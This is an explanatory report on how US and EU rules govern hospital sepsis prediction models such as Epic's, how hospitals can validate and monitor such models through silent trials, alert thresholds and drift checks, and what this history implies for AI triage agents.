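In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that people tend to follow automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to question them, so software for time-critical decisions shouldn't count as mere support. One of its examples of a medical device was a program that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff. The guidance came out within a few weeks of version 2's release, if Epic's August date is right.

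However, guidance is only the agency's reading of the law. It doesn't bind companies or by itself take a product off the market. Hundreds of hospitals went on to use version 2.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

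Law firms disagree about how much changed. In one revision, the FDA says it generally won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, provided only one option is clinically appropriate. But this policy doesn't cover software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

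The other important revision seems to have the opposite effect. The FDA removed its earlier discussion of automation and time-critical decisions as factors in deciding whether software only supports a clinician. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that this lets companies offer more without their software counting as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation, because most of the old policies remain.

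Covington's view looks more accurate for sepsis alerts. According to the research-training provider CITI Program, the new guidance still lists time-critical alarms, including sepsis alerts, as examples of devices. The FDA therefore kept its conclusion about sepsis alerts even though it dropped a general argument. A company that wanted to rely on that omission would have to explain why the example didn't apply to its product.

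The Deterioration Index probably doesn't qualify for exclusion either, since it warns of events within hours. Epic's readmission and end-of-life models have a better case because they predict events weeks or months ahead, and a model that predicts missed appointments doesn't make a medical recommendation. These are inferences from the criteria. The FDA decides product by product, and the outcome can depend on what the vendor says its software is for.

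### A label that lasted two years

The federal government also sets requirements through ONC's voluntary certification program for record software. More than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A vendor can hardly do business with hospitals without certification, so ONC's conditions are almost as binding as law.

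ONC applied this power to predictive models in a 2024 rule known as HTI-1. Vendors had to comply from December 31, 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. A vendor that supplied a predictive tool with its certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, together often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks and training data, how well it performed, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain it. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks after release.

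ONC has now withdrawn both duties. It finalized its HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026, and the rule takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The labels will have lasted three days less than two years. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven.

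ONC's main reasons for the change were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. When it proposed the change, it also cited the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Most of the sepsis models that the cards described also lack demonstrated clinical utility.

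The point about clinicians is probably true, but the cards were meant for the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and that some gave this reason. The committee that decides whether nurses get a model's alerts needs to know what data the model was trained on, even if the nurses don't. The California Attorney General (2026) also urged ONC to keep the cards, calling transparency the "building block for accountability".

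ONC's handover to other regulators also leaves a gap in oversight. The FDA doesn't review tools that the Cures Act excludes. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by their decision tools, but a model that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases in every racial group performs poorly without discriminating.

Cost is the stronger argument for the change, but ONC's headline savings figure is weak evidence of what the cards cost, because it covers the whole rule, including many old requirements that have nothing to do with AI. The government puts the savings at $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year forever, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. In the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also argues that easier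 certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice, though that choice is worth less to hospitals that have lost a standard way to compare the products.

Hospitals will probably lose less than the strongest critics fear, because vendors wrote their own model cards and only users could see them. A card for the first Epic model could have accurately stated an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three organizations. An expert would have noticed that the outcome was a billing code and asked which scores Epic had counted, but a hospital without an expert would have seen a respectable number. The cards were most useful to hospitals that already knew what to ask, and those hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends.

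The loss of the risk-management duty may matter more. HTI-1 made vendors partly responsible for their models after the sale. From December 28, if the FDA hasn't treated a model as a device, it is up to each hospital to watch for a decline in the model's accuracy.

### Accreditors and the European Union

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, check the tool on local patients, monitor it in use, and report safety problems confidentially to an independent body. These reports would begin to fill the gap that Pew described. But the guidance is voluntary, so the hospitals most likely to follow it are those that were already checking their tools.

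European law goes much further on paper. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, which would include most sepsis alerts. It also lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document the training data, state its accuracy in the instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and keep monitoring it after sale. Hospitals must assign competent staff to oversee the system and must act if they see a problem.

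The Act's rules were originally due to apply to triage systems from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

These duties still fall short of what the Michigan team did. An assessment body reviews the developer's technical file but doesn't publish it. A European hospital would get a stated accuracy figure that someone other than the developer has examined, which is more than US hospitals got with the first Epic model. But outside researchers might still have to wait years for a result they can check.

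### The first cleared sepsis monitor

Bayesian Health, which grew out of the Johns Hopkins research on the TREWS alert system, announced on May 12, 2026, that the FDA had cleared its sepsis software. The company calls it the first AI tool cleared to monitor patients continuously for sepsis (Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). If that is right, hospitals had by then used both versions of Epic's model for years without this kind of clearance.

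With earlier FDA-cleared sepsis products, a clinician who already suspects sepsis orders a blood test, and the product interprets the result, sometimes with software. Bayesian's tool runs on every inpatient, which is much harder because so few of them have sepsis. The company says 2% to 4% do, compared with 20% to 40% of patients who get a traditional test.

That difference matters for clearance because the share of flags that are right depends on how common sepsis is among the patients monitored. If a product catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, 77% of its flags are right in a group where 30% have sepsis, but only 20% are right where 3% do. A regulator that held both kinds of product to the same sensitivity and specificity would be approving some whose flags are mostly right and others whose flags are mostly wrong.

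Bayesian used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. If the technology differs, the company must show with performance data that the differences raise no new kind of safety question. For software, that usually means testing it against a reference diagnosis. The company doesn't normally have to run a randomized trial, and it doesn't have to show that fewer patients die.

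Bayesian's evidence on deaths comes from the 2022 TREWS research, which covered 764,707 encounters at five hospitals. The company says patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time. This figure compares quick and slow responses, as described earlier, so it doesn't measure the software's own effect. The company also reports that the system caught 82% of cases and that physicians confirmed about one in three alerts. Both results would be better than those of Epic's version 2 in the four-system test, but the definitions differ, and a physician's confirmation isn't the same as meeting the Sepsis-3 criteria.

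Clearance means that the FDA has examined the company's evidence on accuracy. This gives a hospital more assurance than a figure on a customer website, but it doesn't show that the tool helps patients or that it will work as well at a hospital that wasn't in the study.

### Should models need approval before hospitals use them?

Delay is the most serious objection to stricter rules. If the FDA had kept version 2 off the market until the four-system study came out, hospitals would have used a clearly worse model for another three and a half years. Bayesian's clearance also came almost four years after its main study.

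Cost is also a concern. Epic could afford an FDA application for each of its models, but a university hospital that has built a good model and wants to share it with three neighboring hospitals might decide that applying isn't worth it. Epic, which already supplies most hospitals' records, would then gain an even larger share of the market.

The third objection is that a central test can't settle how well a model will work locally. Version 2 needed very different alert thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so no regulator could have picked one that was right for both. In an example from Pew, software that searched records for lung cancer patients with certain mutations worked well in Washington state but much less well in Kentucky, where the records used different terms for types of cancer. Local training makes central testing harder, because each hospital that refits version 2 ends up with a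 slightly different model. The FDA has a partial answer. Since 2024, its final guidance has let a company describe planned changes in advance, with the tests each one must pass, so that it doesn't need a new application every time.

A hospital might also skip its own test because a model has been cleared, which would leave patients worse off than if the hospital had been warned that nobody had checked the model.

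These objections are strong against a rule that demands a long trial before release, but weaker against a short accuracy test, because the first model's worst fault wasn't local. Epic dated sepsis from the moment clinicians acted, which made the company's AUROC misleading for every hospital. One competent reviewer could have found this in 2018 by asking which scores Epic had counted. Relying on local testing meant hoping that each of 170 customers would find the fault separately, including those with no data scientists. Michigan needed only ten months of its own data to find it.

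Treating the alerts as devices would also help because device makers and hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These reports would miss most silent failures, for the reasons above, but they might have revealed a problem like the surge of alerts in spring 2020 if staff had linked it to harm to a patient.

Official checks can find problems that a vendor has no reason to advertise, but hospitals can use the findings only if they can see them. Medicare has been testing AI from six companies to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, it sent compliance demands to four of them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the software hadn't. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital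 rights group, sued for the records, as Nonalgorithmic describes.

That suggests a less demanding rule than full premarket approval. Before wide release, vendors could be required to publish results from several unrelated hospitals, using a standard definition of sepsis and counting only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected it. These results wouldn't determine the right alert threshold for each hospital or show that the model saves lives, and hospitals would still have to test it on their own patients. But four weeks of analysis is little work for a product that will run in hundreds of hospitals, and Epic already had patient data from three organizations when it built the first version.

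## How can a hospital check a model before and during use?

Before using a model, a hospital can run it on its own patients without showing staff the alerts, measure its accuracy, and choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than staff can handle. This takes a large hospital group a few weeks, but a small hospital may need years to see enough sepsis cases. Once staff see the alerts, accuracy is harder to measure because their response can change whether a patient later counts as a case.

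### Why published tests aren't enough

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no test permanently establishes a model's accuracy, because patients and ways of measuring and recording data differ between hospitals and change over time. They cite a model that predicts death among COVID-19 patients, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but a new hospital could expect a value between 0.63 and 0.87.

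Another example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.78 in an ordinary test but fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients matched on age, pain and other traits, as well as on details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Most of the model's apparent performance came from things other than the fracture, and some of those would change at a hospital with different scanners.

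Epic's version 2 supports the argument, since hospitals needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. But people can also use local variation to excuse a poor model. The first Epic model performed below Epic's advertised range at all nine hospitals in one network, which is hard to blame on any one hospital's patients. Van Calster and colleagues say that good, consistent results from tens of varied hospitals would be reassuring, though they wouldn't guarantee that the model works at the next one.

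### Decide what counts as a case

The hospital should choose its outcome label and time window before anyone looks at the results, because different choices can give the same model very different AUROCs. The window should also leave staff time to act. Gallo and colleagues report that when Stanford tested the Epic Deterioration Index on 6,232 of its own patients, it looked for events 6 to 18 hours after a score. For sepsis, the hospital should report accuracy using only scores from before the first antibiotic, culture or lactate order, in addition to its other results.

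The database query that applies the label can also contain mistakes. Dutta and colleagues checked theirs by reading 35 randomly chosen patient records. That is a sensible minimum, but even if the query was right in all 35, it could still be wrong for up to about 8% of patients.

Reading charts can also reveal errors in the label. Wong and colleagues describe manual review by physicians as the standard for judging automated labels, and acknowledge that Sepsis-3 criteria agree with it imperfectly. The label leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so only someone reading the chart can find them.

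Chart review is slow, especially when charts are chosen at random. If 1 in 100 unflagged patients had sepsis, a doctor would have to read about 100 of their charts to find each case. The hospital will find more missed cases by reading the charts of unflagged patients who died or moved to intensive care, although that sample can't by itself give the model's overall sensitivity. At least two people should read each chart, since experienced reviewers often disagree about when sepsis began.

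### Run the model silently

The next step is a silent trial, also called a shadow trial (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). The hospital tests the model on live data but hides the scores from staff. Care doesn't change, so the model's alerts can't affect who counts as a case.

The five-and-a-half-month trial at Mass General Brigham is a good example for sepsis. Many others are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and found 75 that described a silent trial. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC and positive predictive value, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against the patients' actual conditions. The review found no formal guidelines for these trials. Lana Tikhomirov, its corresponding author, called the lack of guidance "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls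 for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

The silent trial has to come before launch, because hospitals find it hard to switch off alerts that staff rely on, as they did at the four health systems that tested version 2. A hospital that already uses version 1 can still run version 2 silently beside it. Version 1's alerts will affect the results somewhat, but version 2's will not.

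### How many patients does the trial need?

The number of sepsis cases limits the precision of a sensitivity estimate, however many other patients the hospital sees. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance d on either side of an expected sensitivity p, the usual approximation is:

cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

A hospital needs 369 sepsis cases (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05²) to estimate a sensitivity near 60% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If sepsis occurs in 3.3% of encounters, as it did across the four health systems, the hospital needs about 11,200 encounters to get that many cases.

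| Margin | Sepsis cases | Encounters | At 10,000 encounters a month | At 1,000 encounters a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | 2,800 | 9 days | 3 months |
| ±5 points | 369 | 11,200 | 5 weeks | 11 months |
| ±3 points | 1,025 | 31,100 | 3 months | 2.6 years |

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases. With that many, the margin of error for sensitivity is roughly 7 to 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a very poor model but not to choose between two similar ones.

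A hospital can estimate the PPV with less data, because every flagged patient counts toward it. If 369 cases produced about 1,100 flags at a PPV of 20%, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points. A small hospital can therefore learn what share of its alerts are false long before it learns what share of cases the model misses.

The table is somewhat optimistic because repeat visits by one patient add less information than the same number of visits by different patients, and some patients with sepsis never get a usable score. At Michigan, 30% of cases had no usable score, so the hospital would need about 527 cases to get 369 usable ones. A five-week trial in summer also can't show how the model performs in flu season, so a large hospital may want to run a longer trial than the formula requires.

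The smallest hospitals can't realistically supply as many patients as the formula requires. Dutta and colleagues studied a group of hospitals that included two critical access hospitals, a federal category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Those two had a combined 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, one of them would need more than three years to reach 369. Such a hospital could accept a wider margin, pool its results with similar hospitals, or rely partly on tests done elsewhere.

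### Using another hospital's results

A small hospital that relies on someone else's test needs to know whether the patients in that test were similar to its own. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make that comparison patient by patient. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then tries to rebuild it, on data from the developer's patients. The network rebuilds data well for similar patients and badly for others, so a large error identifies an unfamiliar patient. The tester then measures the prediction model's accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar patients.

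If the model does badly only on patients unlike those in its training data, the hospital could refit it with data from more of these patients or avoid using it for them. Poor results on patients similar to those in the training data are more worrying, because they suggest that the model doesn't work reliably even for the patients it was designed for.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried this on Dutch heart-valve patients. In several tests, a model that seemed poor overall did as well as its developers had found when the researchers looked only at certain groups of patients like those used to develop it. In other tests, a model had respectable overall results but did poorly in particular groups.

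The method could suit proprietary models, because a vendor could share the trained autoencoder without sharing any patient records. But nobody appears to have tried it on a sepsis model. Two hospitals with identical patients could also get different results from the same model if their staff behave differently, for example if one orders lactate tests much earlier.

### Choose a threshold that staff can keep up with

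The silent trial shows how many alerts each threshold would have produced, so the hospital can choose a threshold that keeps alerts to a number its staff can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends agreeing on an alert budget with the clinical team in advance. Its example is a 20-bed intensive care unit where software scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of the 120 daily scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and at a PPV of 20% about five of them are false. A unit that will tolerate only two alerts a day has to keep the alert rate below 1.7%.

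In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), Chan, Han and colleagues calculated the best threshold for flagging patients, given a set amount of staff time. They used data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, where a physician assistant watches about 200 patients per shift. They assumed the assistant would check 10% of unflagged patients, for example because a nurse asked, and 60% of flagged patients.

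If the threshold is too high, the assistant has time to spare. If it's too low, flags for low-risk patients use up time that should have gone to sicker ones. With M checks available for N patients, the best share of patients to flag is:

share flagged = (M/N − 0.1) ÷ 0.5, or 8% if that is larger

The 8% applies to version 2 of Epic's model at these hospitals. The assistant should get that many flags even when very busy, because those patients are more likely to have sepsis than the ones they would otherwise check. The formula gives these numbers:

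| Checks possible per shift | Patients to flag, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 |

A fixed threshold that flags 40 patients is therefore right only if the assistant can make 40 checks. In the simulations, the assistant reached up to 40% fewer sepsis cases in time with a fixed threshold than with the best one.

The model with the higher AUROC wasn't always the better choice. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.826, and one that Chan and colleagues built had 0.806. But when the assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks, the second model found 13% more cases on average because it was better at identifying sepsis among the very highest scores.

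These simulations assume that every patient with sepsis whom the assistant checks gets timely treatment, and the 10% and 60% are estimates from a clinician at the hospitals. A hospital shouldn't copy the thresholds, but it can easily measure how many alerts its staff can answer and how often they respond.

The hospital should also review a sample of alerts before launch to see what triggers them. In a Michigan children's intensive care unit, sepsis alerts fired more than twice as often as the staff wanted, and routine respiratory treatments prompted about 15% of them, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. A silent trial could have caught that problem, but probably not the alerts that kept repeating when a nurse left the screening form incomplete.

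### Randomize at launch

The best time for a hospital to test whether the alerts help patients is at launch, because no one depends on them yet. The hospital can switch them on for a random half of patients, as MetroHealth did, or ward by ward in random order. A single hospital will usually have too few patients to detect a difference in deaths, but it may have enough to detect a difference in time to antibiotics.

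Vendors also update their models faster than anyone can run trials. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing data from an old trial to test a new version. Suppose the new trial needs 2,000 flagged patients, and the old version would have flagged 65% of them too. The researchers could reuse data from up to 1,300 patients in the old trial and recruit only the 700 or so whom the new version alone flags. In simulated breast-screening trials, this cut recruitment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million.

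The 65% comes from two sepsis models that Nercessian and colleagues trained to predict the same outcome from the same data. The two versions of Epic's sepsis model probably agree less, because Epic trained them on different definitions of sepsis. In the breast-cancer data, two models trained to predict different outcomes shared only 2.5% of their highest-risk patients.

The method also assumes that staff respond to alerts the same way in both trials, which seems unlikely if the new version has fewer false alarms. It requires an old trial to reuse, and for Epic's sepsis model the obvious candidate is MetroHealth's, which had 598 patients.

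### Alerts change the data used to judge them

In this invented example, a model flags 300 of 1,000 patients. The first column shows the silent trial. In the second, staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of the events among flagged patients. In the third, staff prevent no events, but they order cultures and antibiotics in response to the alerts, which makes 20 more flagged patients meet the definition of sepsis.

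| | Alerts hidden | Alerts prevent events | Alerts create labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 300 flagged patients | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Cases among the 700 unflagged patients | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 67% |
| Measured PPV | 20% | 10% | 27% |

The model ranks patients identically in all three columns, yet it appears to perform worst when it helps patients most and best when it only leads staff to order more tests and drugs.

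Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the first problem using a published hospital model. The measured AUROC fell sharply as they made treatment after an alert more common and more effective, although the model's real accuracy hadn't changed. They warn that a hospital could abandon a useful model for this reason. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes the reverse danger, a model that harms patients but still appears accurate. For example, if doctors treat patients less actively because the model predicts a poor outcome, more of those patients may die, which makes the prediction look right.

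That paper also suggests that successful prevention might explain some poor results, and cites Wong's earlier work. Prevention is very unlikely to explain the 2021 Michigan study's results. The alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 more sepsis cases in ten months, or two-thirds of all the sepsis cases the model flagged, for its true sensitivity to have been 60% instead of the measured 33%.

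Alerts from one model can also distort another model's performance figures. In a simulation described in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicts death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after the hospital started using a kidney-injury model. A hospital that runs both a sepsis model and a deterioration model should record each model's alerts and how staff responded to them.

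Retraining on the altered data can make the model worse. If alerts lead staff to treat patients with low blood pressure so well that few develop sepsis, a refitted model may give low blood pressure less weight. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates can remove useful signals this way. Data from before the alerts began is the safest for a local refit, though it gets older every year.

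### Partial remedies

Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Ansari, Baur, Singh and Admon on this problem and write that the problem has "no standard solution". The steady sepsis rates at their four sites make a large rise in labels unlikely. But prevented cases can offset newly labelled ones, leaving the total almost unchanged even though both affect the results.

Withholding alerts from a random group of patients gives a much clearer answer. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk or deny them attention once the alerts are part of normal care. That objection would be strong if anyone had shown that version 2 saves lives, but nobody has, so a hospital could reasonably withhold its alerts while staff continue their usual checks.

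Time is a bigger obstacle, because a system with 10,000 encounters a month that withheld alerts from 5% of them would see only 16 or 17 sepsis cases a month in that group and would need almost two years to reach 369. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more limited test that uses a fixed number of cases to decide whether predictions are changing outcomes at all. The hospital can repeat the test later. If predictions aren't changing outcomes, the hospital can trust its ordinary accuracy figures, but it should also reconsider whether to keep sending the alerts.

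Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the figures mathematically. The hospital estimates how much the alerts changed the overall event rate, from the rise in treatment and the effect of that treatment. It then calculates:

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (change in event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the second column of the example, the observed PPV is 10%, the event rate fell by 3 percentage points, and the model flagged 30% of patients. The corrected PPV is 0.10 − (−0.03 ÷ 0.30), or 20%, the same as in the silent trial.

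The calculation is easy once the hospital knows the effect of treatment, but the effect of early treatment for sepsis is uncertain. The method also assumes one prediction per patient or encounter, while Epic's models make one every 15 minutes.

More simply, the hospital can track figures that the alerts affect less. In the example, the share of unflagged patients who become cases is 5.7% in every column, because staff had no alert to respond to. Ansari and colleagues show that this holds as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. The hospital can also track how many alerts come after a clinician has ordered antibiotics or tests, since an alert can't have caused an order that came before it.

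### Watch for drift

A model can keep ranking patients correctly while its predicted risks become badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. It predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001, when the real rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% in 2011, when the real rate was 2.8%. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

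The likely result for a model that sends alerts is too many or too few alerts. A score in Epic's version 2 isn't a percentage risk, so the hospital should use its silent trial to measure how often patients in each score range develop sepsis, and then check whether those rates change.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect a small change that persists. Each month the hospital calculates:

new total = old total + observed cases − expected cases − allowance

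If the total falls below zero, it restarts at zero. Suppose a hospital expects 33 cases a month, sets the allowance at 3, and investigates if the total passes 25. A single month with 42 cases could easily be chance, but 42 cases every month would add 6 (42 − 33 − 3) to the total each month, and the hospital would investigate after five months. The hospital would keep a second total to detect months with too few cases.

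The hospital should set the CUSUM limit from its own data. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) found that a limit tuned on one group of patients didn't work reliably on another, though it used only synthetic data. Alerts interfere with this check too, because a model that helps prevent cases also makes observed cases fall below expected ones. According to Ansari and colleagues, simulations suggest that one version of the method becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more.

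### Decide in advance when to switch it off

Hospital managers should write the rules for stopping a model before launch, because they may find reasons to keep it once they have announced it and trained staff to use it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organizations retire models.

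*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example of such rules. Staff review calibration and AUROC every quarter, and they revalidate the model if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10%. If that 10% is a relative change, it is too sensitive for a small hospital, because one that expects 99 sepsis cases a quarter would exceed it by chance about a third of the time. Successful alerts can lower the AUROC, but falling below a fixed limit is still a reasonable reason to investigate.

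A hospital's rules might look like this, with invented numbers that each hospital would replace with its own:

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Alerts exceed the agreed daily budget by half for a week | Pauses alerts to ward staff and sends them to a small review team |
| Over three months, most correct alerts come after a clinician's first order | Switches the model off unless a new threshold fixes the timing |
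| Sepsis among unflagged patients doubles from the silent-trial rate | Reads those patients' charts and checks the model's inputs within two weeks |
| The vendor changes the model, or the laboratory changes a test the model uses | Runs the new set-up silently before relying on it |
| A year passes without evidence of faster treatment or better outcomes | Switches the model off unless a named committee votes to keep it |

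The first rule would have covered the surge of alerts in spring 2020, when Michigan had to decide what to do during the pandemic. The last rule matters most for a model that is free and already installed, because without it nobody has to justify keeping the model.

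## What does this history imply for letting AI agents triage patients?

The history of the sepsis models supports making an AI agent prove itself at each hospital before it acts alone, at least where a mistake would be hard to undo. It gives no good reason to keep AI out of triage altogether. A triage agent is an AI system that itself decides or acts on how urgently staff see or treat a patient, whereas the Epic models only show staff a score. The argument from those models to agents goes roughly like this:

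1. Triage errors often come to light late or never.
2. Developers' tests can measure the wrong thing.
3. The same software performs differently at different hospitals.
4. A hospital should therefore wait for a test on its own current patients before it lets an agent act.

The sepsis record supports the three factual claims, but the conclusion also requires a fourth, that waiting for the evidence harms patients less than acting without it. This is true of some triage decisions and false of others, so much depends on what the agent would be allowed to do.

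### Would anyone notice the errors?

An agent that ranks a patient too low can fail without anyone noticing. A woman with early sepsis might wait four hours, get sicker and go to intensive care, and staff would blame the disease. Or she might go home and die at another hospital, whose records the first hospital never sees. The Michigan researchers found the first Epic model's missed cases only by reviewing ten months of records.

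Ranking a patient too high is easier to notice than ranking one too low, as long as a person checks. A nurse who answers a false sepsis alert finds a patient without sepsis, and after twenty of these she knows the alerts are unreliable. If an agent gives the antibiotics itself, its false alarms can go unnoticed as well as its misses, because most patients who never had sepsis recover and go home, and their records look much like those of patients who were treated successfully.

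Hospitals may be able to shorten the delay. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a randomized trial of language models that check sepsis care against the SEP-1 measure in near real time, a job that hospitals normally do by hand. Hospitals could use such checks to learn within days whether patients with recognized sepsis got the recommended steps, but the checks would help much less with patients whose sepsis nobody documented.

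### Tests on written cases

A 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched that January, shows how much a result can depend on the choice of cases. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 patient descriptions and tested the tool on each under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

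Those 64 responses cover only two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. On four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the tool fails its users, because the researchers didn't choose the cases to match the mix of emergencies people ask about.

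The details of the errors are more useful than the error rate. In one asthma case, the tool's response mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. All five ketoacidosis errors came when the description included laboratory results, which were only mildly abnormal and seem to have made the tool's advice less cautious.

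Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalyzed the same cases to find out whether such errors come from poor diagnosis or from a poor threshold. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. If missing an emergency is r times as bad as a needless visit, and p is the probability of an emergency, then a model should refer the patient when p × r is greater than 1 − p. That means:

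refer if p > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 17% if a miss is five times as bad, and 9% if it is ten times as bad.

All the models ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. They included GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. Telling GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing needless referrals. ChatGPT Health's trouble therefore looks mostly like a threshold problem, which is much easier to fix than the first Epic Sepsis Model's problem. At many hospitals, that model ranked patients so poorly that changing the threshold could not have fixed it.

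This is encouraging, but those AUROCs depend on the same two emergencies. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer of them than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same false-alarm rate, so the threshold doesn't fully explain the misses.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* adds a comparison of three newer models on written respiratory questions. The table gives the share of responses that were less urgent than they should have been:

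| Model | Cases | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Asthma and ketoacidosis | 52% |
| ChatGPT Health | Four textbook emergencies | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 | Asthma and ketoacidosis | 0–6% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | High-risk respiratory cases | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High-risk respiratory cases | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | High-risk respiratory cases | 22% |

Each of the last three rows is based on 50 cases, so the true rate behind the 8% could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

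The three models in the middle row also raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies. About 11% of the cases in that analysis were emergencies, which is probably far more than a consumer tool sees. If 2% of users had an emergency, even a model that caught every one with a 12% false-alarm rate would be right in only about one in seven emergency referrals, because emergencies are so rare. That is close to the PPV of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan.

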